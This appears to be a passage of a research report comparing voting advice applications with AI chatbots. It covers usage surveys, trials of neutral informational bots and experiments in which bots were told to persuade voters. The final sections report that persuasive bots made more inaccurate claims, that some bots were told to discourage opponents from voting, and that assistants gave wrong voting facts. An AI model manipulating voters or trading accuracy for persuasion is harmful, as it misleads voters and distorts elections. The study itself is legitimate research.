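Less educated and less interested citizens are the least likely to use a VAA, although they have the most to learn from one. Critics call this "preaching to the converted". The evidence that these citizens gain more from using a VAA is strongest for general political knowledge, as in Flanders, and much weaker for votes. Young people, by contrast, use VAAs more than older people, and in Britain they also changed their ratings of the parties more.

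Undecided voters, whose votes respond most to the applications, also seem to be under-represented among users, as they were among the public users of WhoGetsMyVote. In Austria, a considerable share of users in the same year said they already knew how they would vote, according to research that Wurthmann and colleagues cite.

If the British estimates hold and only undecided users change their votes, the average effect follows from their share among the users:

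average effect = share of users who are undecided × 6.7 points

The average effect is 0.7 points if one user in ten is undecided and 3.4 points if half are, so the same advice could move about five times as many votes per user in the less decided group. Forecasters who apply VAA findings to AI assistants therefore need to know what share of the people who consult an assistant have not yet chosen a party.

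## How many voters ask AI assistants about their vote

VAAs reach far more voters than AI assistants do. In the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, more than half of the voting-age population used a VAA at recent elections, according to post-election surveys collected by Garzia and Ferreira da Silva. In surveys on AI assistants, the figures range from about 3% to 15%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions.

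### The reach of voting advice applications

VAAs took a long time to reach that many people. Dutch usage doubled over roughly two decades, and usage in Denmark, Norway and Sweden doubled in a little over one. Finland's 68% in 2023 was close to the official turnout of 72.6% at that election. Switzerland, with 20%, and Germany are at the low end, although both have had well-known applications for nearly twenty years. Usage is higher where more parties compete, as one would expect, since voters there have more parties to compare.

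The German figure is old because the national election study dropped its question on VAAs after 2013. Usage counts are more recent but less exact. Garzia and colleagues note that the Wahl-O-Mat recorded about 26 million uses before the 2025 federal election. Germany has about 60 million eligible voters, so the application reached at most 43% of them, and repeat use makes the true share lower. Frese and colleagues' estimate that more than a quarter of the electorate uses it regularly is consistent with that limit.

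The survey figures are probably too high as well. Election studies tend to ask about VAAs only once they are popular, so the comparison leaves out countries with low usage. People who answer these studies are also more likely to vote than the general public, and voters are more likely than nonvoters to use a VAA.

### Five surveys and five different questions

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed British adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election for *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. De León, Votta and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam asked citizens before the Dutch election of October 2025 whether they expected to consult a chatbot. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) cites a poll from before the British local elections of May 2026.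 Two surveys cover the US midterm elections of November 2026. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai (2026), reports a poll that the firm Change Research ran in May. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) presents a survey that the Pew Research Center ran in October.

| Place and date | Respondents | What they said | Share | Source |
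|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, July 2024 | 2,499 eligible voters | Had asked a chatbot for information or advice on current affairs or politics in the past four weeks | 13% | Luettgau and colleagues |
| Netherlands, October 2025 | 1,220 citizens | Were likely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues | 10% | de León and colleagues |
| UK, May 2026 | Voters | Had used a chatbot to decide how to vote | nearly 5% | Erikson |
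| US, May 2026 | 1,892 registered voters | Were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% | caucusai |
| US, October 2026 | 5,273 adults | Were using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% | Van Green |

Usage in Britain almost certainly rose between 2024 and 2026, although the 2026 figure is less than half the 2024 figure. The 2024 question covered any political topic, while the 2026 figure is for people who wanted help with their vote.

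### Seeking facts

The 13% figure for 2024 may include people who never asked a chatbot about the election. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes the 13% as seeking information "directly relevant to their electoral choice". But the answer they ticked was "UK current affairs or political issues", with the general election as one example, so someone who had asked only about the war in Ukraine would count. When the same respondents listed the sources they had used to find out about politics, 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search.

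The American figures also shrink as the question gets narrower. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April survey of 1,000 US adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, so up to 44% did so at least occasionally. Pew asked about news in August, and *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 35% of adults got news from chatbots at least rarely, but only 15% did so sometimes or often. When Pew asked specifically about the 2026 elections in October, the share was 8%. The samples differed, but sampling error cannot explain a drop from 44% to 8%. Many people have asked a chatbot something political at some point, but few of them do so for a particular election.

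### Asking for a recommendation

Pew also asked the chatbot users in its October survey what they wanted. Among those who used chatbots for election information, 76% had looked for candidates' positions, 71% had checked something they had heard elsewhere and 65% had asked about candidates' lives and careers, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Forty per cent had sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. As a share of all adults that is

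0.08 × 0.40 = 0.032

or about 3%. The 40% rests on 427 people and has a margin of error of 5.7 points, so a range of roughly 2.5% to 4% is reasonable. Even this may be too high for the role that most resembles a VAA, because somebody who asks how to go about choosing has not necessarily asked for a name.

The British figure of nearly 5% is close to the American one and seems to measure much the same thing. Erikson doesn't give the sample size or the exact question, so the British figure deserves less weight than Pew's.

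The Dutch figure of 10% is the most useful for comparison with VAAs, because more than half of Dutch voters use one. VAAs therefore still seem to reach at least five times as many people there as assistants do, and probably more, since the Dutch question included advice on "issues" and measured only how likely people were to seek advice. De León and colleagues extrapolate their result to 1.8 million citizens, which is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. A tenth of the roughly 13 million eligible voters would be 1.3 million.

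In practice, facts and recommendations are hard to separate. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026), a New York Times report, describes a Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined. She then asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, and got a suggestion for mayor. A voter in Baltimore asked Claude only for bullet points on each candidate, checked some of the links and filled in his ballot on the spot. Pew would probably have counted the first voter under suggestions and the second under positions, although an assistant shaped both ballots.

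Most of the voters in the article had a clear political leaning and were choosing among candidates who shared it. A Democrat in California faced 61 candidates for governor and used Claude to choose between two Democrats. In a primary, party labels don't help voters choose between candidates of the same party, and in local contests voters often know little about the candidates beyond their party. Primaries and local contests are the American elections where voters face a problem like the one VAAs solve in countries with many parties.

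### Meeting AI summaries in a search engine

Search engines now put AI-written answers above the links, so a voter can read one without choosing to consult an AI system. In August 2026, 77% of US adults said they came across such summaries at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). In the same survey, 59% said they saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Some of the rise may come from people noticing the summaries more.

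These figures cover searches on any subject. The closest figure for elections comes from Change Research, which found that 62% of registered voters were likely to use Google Search to learn about candidates, four times as many as planned to ask a chatbot. Nobody seems to know how many political searches produce an AI summary. But if one in four of those searchers read one while looking up a candidate, about 15% of voters would get AI-written election information this way, as many as planned to ask a chatbot.

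People also tend to stop searching once they see a summary. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025), an analysis of browsing from March 2025, found that people who saw a summary clicked through to other websites less often. For forecasting, though, summaries should be treated as sources of facts. The query usually contains nothing about the voter's own views, so a summary cannot match her to a party, and the evidence on top-ranked parties does not apply to summaries.

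### Who asks assistants

Like VAA users, people who ask assistants tend to be young. In Pew's October survey, 11% of adults under 50 and 4% of older adults used chatbots for election information. In the Netherlands, 17% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask for advice, as did 8% of those aged 35 to 54 and 6% of those 55 and over. Change Research found 21% among voters under 35 and 8% among those over 65.

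This age gap is proportionally larger than the one for VAAs in countries where they are popular. If half of an electorate uses a VAA and use is 20 points higher among 30-year-olds than among 60-year-olds, the shares might be 60% and 40%, a ratio of 1.5. Pew notes that the age pattern in election use broadly follows that in overall chatbot use, so the gap may narrow as older people start using assistants for other things.

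Change Research also found a higher share among voters of colour than white voters (21% against 12%) and a slightly higher share among men than women (17% against 13%). There is no clear gender gap among VAA users.

The evidence is weakest on whether users have made up their minds, the trait that matters most for forecasts. In the one available comparison, 9% of registered voters who had not decided between the Democrats and the Republicans for Congress expected to ask a chatbot about candidates, compared with 15% of Democratic and 17% of Republican voters. The undecided were also less likely to use every other source. Erikson's argument that assistants could bring advice to people whom VAAs miss is plausible, but this comparison suggests otherwise.

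Suppose that 15% of voters are undecided, and that 9% of them ask an assistant, compared with 16% of other voters. The undecided would then make up 9% of those who ask (1.35/14.95), so an assistant's audience would contain a smaller share of persuadable voters than the electorate does. However, the poll's undecided subgroup was probably small, and voters who have chosen a party can still be undecided between its candidates. The voters in the Inquirer article would have counted as decided in this poll, yet several of them let an assistant help them pick a candidate.

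### What intention questions and panels get wrong

Asking people what they expect to do usually gives a higher figure than asking what they have done. In the British poll of 2026, one voter in seven was open to using a chatbot to decide, but only a third as many had done so. In the United States, 15% expected in May to ask chatbots about candidates, and 8% were using them for election information in October. These gaps don't measure exactly how many people failed to follow through on a plan, because being open to something is weaker than planning it and the two American polls sampled different groups. Change Research polled registered voters, who are presumably more interested in elections than adults in general.

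De León and colleagues suspect the opposite error, because people under-report behaviour they think others disapprove of. Two surveys give this some support. In their own, 69% were worried about other people getting incorrect political information from AI tools, and in Verasight's, 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide on a candidate. But discomfort may also keep people from asking, in which case the low figures are accurate.

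Pew's 8% is the best available figure for the midterms, but it is probably somewhat too low for the campaign as a whole. Pew finished its interviews on 18 October, 16 days before the election, and missed everybody who first turned to a chatbot after that. Many Dutch voters open a VAA only in the final days, and de León and colleagues expect the same of chatbots. A survey after the election would include these people. The Republican-aligned Center for Campaign Innovation interviewed 1,545 voters after the midterms about how they got their information, but *A New Survey Tackles the Question* (Greenwood 2026) mostly highlights its results on campaign outreach, social media and fundraising texts.

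How pollsters recruit respondents affects results most when the behaviour is rare. Change Research recruited respondents through online advertisements and text messages and surveyed them all online, which favours people who spend time on the internet and are more likely to use chatbots. Pew draws its panel at random and interviewed 236 people by telephone, but its cumulative response rate, which accounts for people who declined to join the panel or left it, was still only 3%.

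Polls that anyone can join also attract fake respondents, which Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, counts among the problems of polling in 2026. If a share f of the sample is fake and half of the fakes say yes, then

measured share = (1 − f) × true share + f × 0.5

If the true share were 5% and 4% of respondents were fake, the poll would show 6.8%, overstating the use of assistants by more than a third. The same share of fake respondents would hardly change an estimate of VAA use in a country where half the electorate uses one.

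### How fast reach is growing

No pollster has yet asked the same population the same question about assistants and voting at two elections, so the growth in reach has to be inferred from other uses. Haner's figure for getting news from chatbots rose from 9% in 2025 to 15% a year later, although only 1% of adults prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. The early internet spread at a comparable speed. According to caucusai, the share of US voters who looked for political information online rose from 4% in 1996 to 18% in 2000 and 29% in 2004.

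If the share of adults who use chatbots for election information also grew by two thirds a year, Pew's 8% would become 22% by the 2028 presidential election, slightly above the reach of VAAs in Switzerland. This projection is weak because it relies on a single year's growth in a different activity. A presidential election also attracts more attention than a midterm, which would push the figure up even if people's habits didn't change.

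## Trials of chatbots built to inform voters

Most people who ask a chatbot about an election want to know what the candidates or parties propose. Several research teams have built neutral chatbots to answer such questions, or tested ordinary models on them, and measured what voters learned and did afterwards. If these chatbots work like voting advice applications, their users should learn something, move slightly towards a party that suits them and vote about as often as before.

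### A chatbot that answers from party documents

The political scientists Yamil Velez, Donald Green and Semra Sevi built a chatbot, the VAA Bot, for Americans under 35 who identify with no party. Sevi thinks conventional VAAs serve such people badly, because long questionnaires put them off and the tools attract mainly users who already know a lot about politics. The VAA Bot instead talks with each user about the issues they care about most, according to a University of Toronto article on the project (Macdonald 2026).

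The bot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from a chosen set of documents, in this case party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Developers usually cut the documents into short passages and convert each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks what the parties would do about student debt, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the model, which uses them to write its answer.

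The technique makes invented answers less likely but does not prevent them, since the software can pick the wrong passage and the model can misinterpret the text it is given. The developers also choose which documents to include, much as a VAA's editors choose which statements to ask about.

Velez, Green and Sevi tested the bot in three experiments with nearly 2,900 people. The largest had 2,000 participants and took place close to the American election of November 2024. Users' knowledge of the parties' positions improved by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and by about 4 points on other issues. The bot had little effect on party preference or voting intention. The team's preprint, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), also reports weaker effects on vote preferences and opinions of the parties than on knowledge.

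A gain of 13 points is far more than VAAs have achieved. In the Flemish trial of 2024, even the version designed for young people added only two points. Much of the difference is probably because the Flemish researchers asked everyone about the same proposals, whereas the 13-point gain was on issues the user had chosen to discuss, in a country with two large parties. The 4-point gain on other issues is the fairer comparison and is close to the Flemish result. However, voters who ask an assistant about an election also choose the issues, so the 13-point gain may be a better estimate for them.

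### Looking up answers and remembering them

Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025), in *BallotBot*, compared a chatbot with California's official voter guide. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 Californians through Prolific and assigned each to one of three propositions on the November ballot, about the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half received the guide as a web page. The other half received BallotBot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (the July 2024 version) and drew its answers only from the guide.

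Participants then took a five-question quiz with the guide or the bot open beside the questions, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. The groups did equally well on questions answered in the first page or two of the guide. On questions about later pages, BallotBot users answered 89% correctly and guide readers 76%. The bot's users also spent 10% less time on these harder questions, and were about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer.

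This quiz measured how well people could find answers, not whether they knew them. In about 35% of their messages to BallotBot, participants pasted in the quiz question. A week later, when they had to answer without help, both groups got about 66% right, and the interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to +3.0 points. Ash and colleagues had sent everyone a reminder with a link, but only about one participant in seven went back to the guide or the bot during that week. People who returned to BallotBot scored nine points higher than those who did not, but they had chosen to return, so this comparison has the same self-selection problem as the VAA surveys.

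Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with internet search in a trial of 1,147 UK residents. Each participant researched two of four issues (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral was used by 584 participants, and a search engine by the other 563. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four issues before and after their research. Doing the research strengthened belief in the true statements and weakened belief in the false ones, by similar amounts in both groups and with all three models. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average and search users took 20.

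The researchers conclude that chatbots teach as much as search, which is slightly more than their data can show. On the scale of their statistical model, research widened the gap between true and false statements by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of search added 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to +0.13. They had decided beforehand that differences of up to 0.05 were negligible, but the interval extends past that in both directions. Chatbots may therefore have taught anywhere from about a third less than search to about half more. The trial is still good evidence against the fear that chatbots leave users worse informed, since even the lower end of the interval implies a gain.

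A larger American experiment also found little difference between a chatbot conversation and an article. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave 5,432 registered voters AI-written material just before the 2024 election. Some received arguments against rumours about voting by non-citizens or faulty voter rolls, and the control group received material on unrelated election topics. About 90% of participants received the material in a chatbot conversation, and the rest read an article with the same content.

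Both formats reduced belief in the rumours, and the reduction was still measurable when researchers re-interviewed 4,385 participants the week after the election. The article worked about as well as the chatbot, but only about 540 people were in the article groups, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the chatbot. The estimated effect on trust in elections was larger for the chatbot, but that difference is equally uncertain. People may forget the details of a ballot measure sooner than they forget that a rumour is false, which would explain why these effects lasted and BallotBot's did not.

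### Adding a chatbot to a voting advice application

For *In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (2026), the Dutch researchers Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout kept the questionnaire in a copy of the StemWijzer, a VAA, and added a chat window beside each statement. Users could click buttons for an explanation of a key term, the current situation or the arguments on each side, or they could type a question. The software identified the type of question and returned an answer the researchers had written in advance. It did not use a large language model, so it could not invent facts, but it also could not discuss anything the researchers had not foreseen.

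Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 2023, 93 students tried either the chatbot version of a voting advice application (VAA) or a copy without explanations. The researchers repeated the comparison outside the laboratory with 144 people of more varied backgrounds. Users of the chatbot version thought they knew more about politics, but they did no better on factual questions and were no more likely to say they would vote. Before the 2024 European election, another 159 people used either the chatbot version or a VAA with the same kind of information behind ordinary buttons. Participants opened the information more often with the buttons and rated both tools about equally.

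An earlier study with 229 participants, *I Need a CAVAA* (Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2022), did find a gain in factual knowledge, but it compared two tools with different layouts and took place outside an election campaign. The later trials fixed both problems, though they were small. With 144 people, the margin of error for a difference between the two groups is about a third of a standard deviation, so a modest gain in knowledge could have gone undetected.

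The chatbot also led users to choose "neutral" or "no opinion" less often in the questionnaire. An explanation that helps someone take a side can therefore change which party comes first in their results. Kamoen and colleagues cite research in which VAA users had trouble understanding about one statement in five, so this could happen often.

A German pilot study came closer to having a language model handle the whole process. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) recruited 331 people in the week before the 2024 European election. Their bot ran on GPT-4o, which they gave written instructions but no documents. Users first asked whatever they liked, most often about particular parties. The bot then presented up to ten policy statements, explained how the user's answers compared with the positions of the parties the user had selected, and ended with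 a ranking. Only 39% of participants responded to all ten statements.

Participants gave a median answer of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 both when asked whether they understood the political landscape better and when asked whether they felt more motivated to vote. The study had no control group, and 88% of participants had already used the Wahl-O-Mat. People without a degree had about twice the odds of reporting a greater gain in knowledge as people with a master's degree or higher. But people with a positive attitude to AI had three times the odds of reporting one as people with a negative attitude, which suggests that the answers partly measure enthusiasm for the technology.

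### Effects on votes

One neutral chatbot seems to have influenced choices as well as knowledge. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a preregistered experiment in 2024 with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Some used an AI voter guide that answered from the data of Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American politics, and the others used their preferred source of election information. Guide users reported stronger intentions to vote, less hostility towards the other party and a closer match between their policy views and their chosen candidates. They also rated the guide as trustworthy and unbiased, according to *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026).

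VAAs are meant to match voters more closely with a party or candidate, and there are reasons to expect better information to do this. Atkinson and Saproza cite several studies in which less informed voters agreed less with the party they supported. Frese and colleagues similarly concluded that EuroMPmatch had improved the quality of vote switching. However, a voter can reach a closer match either by switching candidates or by adjusting her policy views to fit her current candidate, and only switching changes her vote.

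The table compares the main results with those of VAA trials. The Californian figure for vote choice is the average of the estimates for the three propositions, with more weight given to the more precise ones.

| Outcome | VAA trials | Neutral chatbot trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of party positions | Flanders 2024: +2 points with the youth version, no gain with the standard one | United States: +13 points on issues the user cared about, +4 on others |
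| Knowledge a week or more later | Germany, Italy and France 2024: no significant gain | California 2024: no difference from the voter guide |
| Vote choice | Britain 2024: +3.7 points for the top-ranked party at once, +1.6 (not significant) after the election | United States: little effect. California 2024: +5.6 points for "yes", interval −1 to +13 |
| Intention to vote | Britain 2024: briefly higher among people with little interest in politics | California and Texas 2024: higher. Netherlands 2023: no difference |
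| Reported turnout | Italy 2013: +7.8 to +10.9 points. Other trials: no significant gain | California 2024: −2.3 points, interval −6 to +1 |

The VAA Bot's weak measured effect on party preference is consistent with the VAA record, but also with a somewhat larger true effect. If half of the 2,000 participants in the largest experiment served as controls, the margin of error for the effect on a party's vote share is about 4.4 points before any statistical adjustment. The experiment could easily have missed the 3.7-point effect that Germann and colleagues measured in Britain straight after people used a VAA. It would probably have detected the 6.7-point shift they found among undecided voters. Young Americans without a party might respond like those voters, so the result is evidence against a large effect.

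Sevi suspects that the young participants did not want to align themselves with a party because American politics is so polarised, and thinks the result might differ in Canada. The kind of help they received may also explain the result. The effect in Britain came from seeing a ranking, whereas the VAA Bot was designed to inform people about the parties' positions, leaving them to work out which party matched their views.

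The BallotBot trial is too imprecise to show whether a neutral bot affects votes. Its users were more likely than guide readers to vote "yes" on each of the three propositions, by 1 point on the minimum wage, 8.6 on rent control and 9 on tougher penalties, but none of these differences is statistically significant. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't suggest a lean to the left or right, because rent control and tougher penalties tend to appeal to opposite political camps. More than a third of the original participants had dropped out by then, and they were younger on average than those who stayed.

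*The role of vote advice application in direct-democratic opinion formation* reports that a voting advice application did affect voting intentions a week before a 2017 Swiss referendum on energy policy. The study gave its control group no tool and measured intentions within the same survey, so an effect was easier to find than in BallotBot's trial.

Accurate information can also move opinions in one direction. In the British trial of chatbots and search engines, people who researched an issue became more favourable to progressive statements about it relative to conservative ones. The shift was about the same with a chatbot as with a search engine, which suggests that voters switching from one to the other would not change the balance between parties. But if assistants lead people to read about politics when they otherwise wouldn't, some of them might move to the left. This is speculative,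 because Luettgau and colleagues measured agreement with statements on four issues, and the choice of issues and statements may have produced the pattern.

### Turnout and stated intentions

The Stanford experiment and the German pilot both suggest that a chatbot makes people keener to vote, but neither measured whether they voted. The Stanford evidence is stronger because the control group also spent time on election information, so thinking about the election cannot by itself explain the increase. But the researchers recorded only what people said they would do, and a similar increase among less interested users in the British VAA study had disappeared three days later.

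BallotBot's researchers asked about turnout after the election and found no increase. In the control group, 93% said they had voted for president, which left little room for turnout to rise. The researchers had recruited people who were already likely to vote, or to report that they had. A trial could detect an effect on turnout much better by recruiting people who often abstain and checking official voting records.

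Participants may also give the answer they think is expected. Someone paid to spend ten minutes with a voter guide has an obvious reason to say afterward that she intends to vote. The control group in the Stanford trial had a weaker reason, because its members used a source they already knew and could not tell that researchers were testing it. Together, the chatbot trials give no reason to forecast higher turnout than the VAA trials did.

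### Purpose-built bots and everyday assistants

A chatbot restricted to a set of documents can decline to answer when they don't cover the question. BallotBot did this in 746 of its 6,805 exchanges (11%), telling the user that the information was not available. A general assistant is not restricted in this way, so it can answer from its training data or the web, and users often cannot tell which it used.

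Accuracy matters most for local and practical questions. *AI and Elections*, by States United, an American organisation that works on election rules, notes that registration deadlines, postal voting and polling places differ between states and even precincts. An answer for the wrong state or year can make a voter miss a deadline. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported just before the American midterms that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that election tools should ideally draw on a curated and verified database.

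The designers of a purpose-built bot also instruct it to inform voters without taking sides, and they decide which subjects it discusses. The findings on neutral chatbots therefore do not cover an everyday assistant that goes on to recommend a party. The British trial is the best evidence on how everyday assistants inform voters, because it tested general models instead of an election tool. However, the researchers chose the topics that participants looked up, and participants had no ballot to fill in.

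The models in these trials, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5, all date from 2024. By September 2026 the default models for consumers included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation. Newer models should make fewer factual errors, which would narrow the gap between assistants and bots restricted to set sources. The Stanford team plans to measure that gap by comparing current models with VoteMate, a nonpartisan assistant that answers questions about a voter's own ballot.

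Better models would not necessarily have a larger effect on votes. BallotBot's users found more correct answers than guide readers but remembered no more a week later, and a more accurate model would not change that. Better models could make a difference if they led more people to ask questions. There is a small sign of this in the BallotBot trial, where about 12% of chatbot users clicked through at the end of the survey to read about another proposition, compared with 7% of guide readers.

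## Trials of chatbots told to persuade

In December 2025, two research teams published trials in which they assigned each chatbot a candidate or policy position and told it to win participants over, whatever the participants believed. A VAA would rank the Conservatives first for a voter who agrees with them on most issues, but a bot assigned to Labour would try to talk her out of supporting them.

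### Bots that argued for a candidate

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before three national elections. In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strong support for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strong support for Donald Trump). They named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate and wrote a few sentences about it. The researchers randomly assigned each person a bot that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump, gave the bot these answers, and told it to make polite, fact-based arguments that addressed the participant's concerns. One model decided whether a reply needed a web search, a second ran any search and a third wrote the reply. After three exchanges, which took about eight minutes, participants placed themselves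 on the scale again.

The Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That figure compares the same people before and after the conversation, and the American trial had no control group. Someone who starts at 100, the Trump end of the scale, can only stay there or move towards Harris, so careless answers alone would look like some persuasion. The gap between people who talked to the Harris bot and people who talked to the Trump bot, 2.9 points overall, is a more reliable estimate because people were randomly assigned to the bots. The regression behind it implies a gap of about 3.7 points among people one standard deviation closer to Trump than average, so most of the 3.9-point shift is probably real.

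The Canadian and Polish experiments, held before the 2025 elections, found much larger effects. Among people who had favoured the other candidate, the share intending to vote for the bot's candidate rose by about 10 percentage points. The Canadian bots ran on models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, which did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were. The table gives the gaps between the two opposing bots under the standard instructions. For votes, the gap is the percentage of participants who intended to vote for a candidate after talking to that candidate's bot, minus the percentage who did after talking to the rival's.

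| Election | Participants | Gap on the 0–100 preference scale [95% interval] | Gap in intended votes, first candidate | Gap in intended votes, second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 [2.0, 3.7] | Harris 3.1 | Trump 2.2 |
| Canada 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 [7.5, 12.6] | Carney 8.4 | Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland 2025, first round | 2,118 | 9.9 [6.7, 13.2] | Trzaskowski 9.5 | Nawrocki 6.3 |

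The gaps grew to 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki when the researchers asked Poles how they would vote in a runoff between the two. Supporters of the other first-round candidates have to choose again in a runoff, so a bot has more undecided voters to persuade.

Lin and colleagues also told the American bots to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and to give the other side's supporters reasons to stay at home. The discouragement had no measurable effect. The encouragement raised supporters' ratings of their own likelihood of voting by about two points out of 100, compared with supporters who had talked to the rival bot. At least half of each group had already answered 100, and among the rest the gain was four to five points. In Canada the bots did not significantly raise these ratings, and in Poland only one candidate's bot did. This is somewhat clearer evidence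 of mobilisation than the VAA trials gave, but these bots were instructed to urge people to vote, and the researchers recorded only what participants said they would do.

Bots moved people furthest on a subject few had thought much about. Just before the 2024 election, 501 Massachusetts residents discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without a strong view, those who talked to a bot arguing for "yes" and those who talked to one arguing for "no" ended up 23 points apart on a 100-point scale. The "yes" bot moved strong opponents 15 points and the "no" bot moved strong supporters six, compared with a control group whose bot argued that cats are better than dogs. Only 99 strong opponents took part, so the 15-point figure could be anywhere from 6 to 24.

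### What was left a month later

The researchers questioned 84% of the American participants again before the election, on average 41 days after the conversation. They then estimated how much of each person's immediate change survived:

change at follow-up = a + b × immediate change + c × initial preference

The estimated share of the change that lasted, b, was 0.34, or about a third. It fell to 0.25 when the researchers assumed that everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view.

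The regression does not use the random assignment, so although it shows that changes of mind during the survey lasted, these include any that the bot did not cause. Lin and colleagues consider other causes unlikely, because only the eight-minute conversation separated the first two measurements. They chose the regression because a simple comparison of the two groups often misses an effect that has shrunk. In their simulations, the comparison detected a lasting effect in 41% of cases and the regression in 85%.

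In the simple comparison, the gap in candidate preference had shrunk to about a quarter of its original size, less than one point, and was no longer significant. Intended votes for Harris were still 3.0 points higher in the group that had talked to her bot (interval 0.4 to 5.5), but the groups did not differ in intended votes for Trump. The claim that a third of the effect lasted for over a month is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

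### Facts, training and personal details

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They recruited 76,977 people in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Each person either talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues or was in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100. On average, a conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the bot's position, and it moved those who had disagreed at the outset 15.2 points.

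Part of the effect comes from the conversation itself. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. This matters for the comparison with VAAs because their results pages cannot respond to users' objections.

Larger models persuaded more, but size mattered less than how developers trained the models after the initial training on large amounts of text. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a user's mind most. The bot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This method added 2.3 points to the open models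 but less than one point to the commercial ones. It raised a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o, so a campaign would not need an expensive model.

Bots told to supply facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for bots told only to be as persuasive as possible. Bots told to appeal to the user's moral values, or to draw out the user's views first, were less persuasive than bots told only to persuade. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion.

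Personal details made little difference in the British research. The researchers gave some bots the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, education and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues instructed some bots to ignore what the participant had told them. This lowered the effect by 1.6 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 6.0 to a gain of 2.9, so the trial could have missed a substantial loss. The British evidence is stronger because the sample was much larger.

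When Lin and colleagues told bots to avoid facts, the gap between the opposing bots fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. The instruction also banned counter-evidence, critical thinking and every kind of reasoned argument, so the drop is not direct proof that facts do the persuading. A referee for the journal objected that it was hard to imagine a meaningful reply under such rules, and the researchers answered with examples in which the bots compared the economy to a ship or a garden. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to arguments more than to metaphors and encouragement. The British study makes it more likely that facts are the important part of an argument, because it linked persuasion to the number of claims.

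### Persuasive bots made more false claims

In all three countries of the Nature study, bots for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than bots for the rival, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), even though the researchers' standard instructions asked for fact-based arguments. The accuracy scores partly measure one-sidedness, because the AI model that checked the claims gave 0 out of 100 to passages it rated as subjective, including praise of Harris's openness. But subjective praise was common on both sides, so it does not easily explain the difference. Twelve other models showed the same imbalance between arguments for Harris and for Trump.

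Hackenburg and colleagues found that 81% of their bots' claims were accurate, but whatever made a bot more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conversations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

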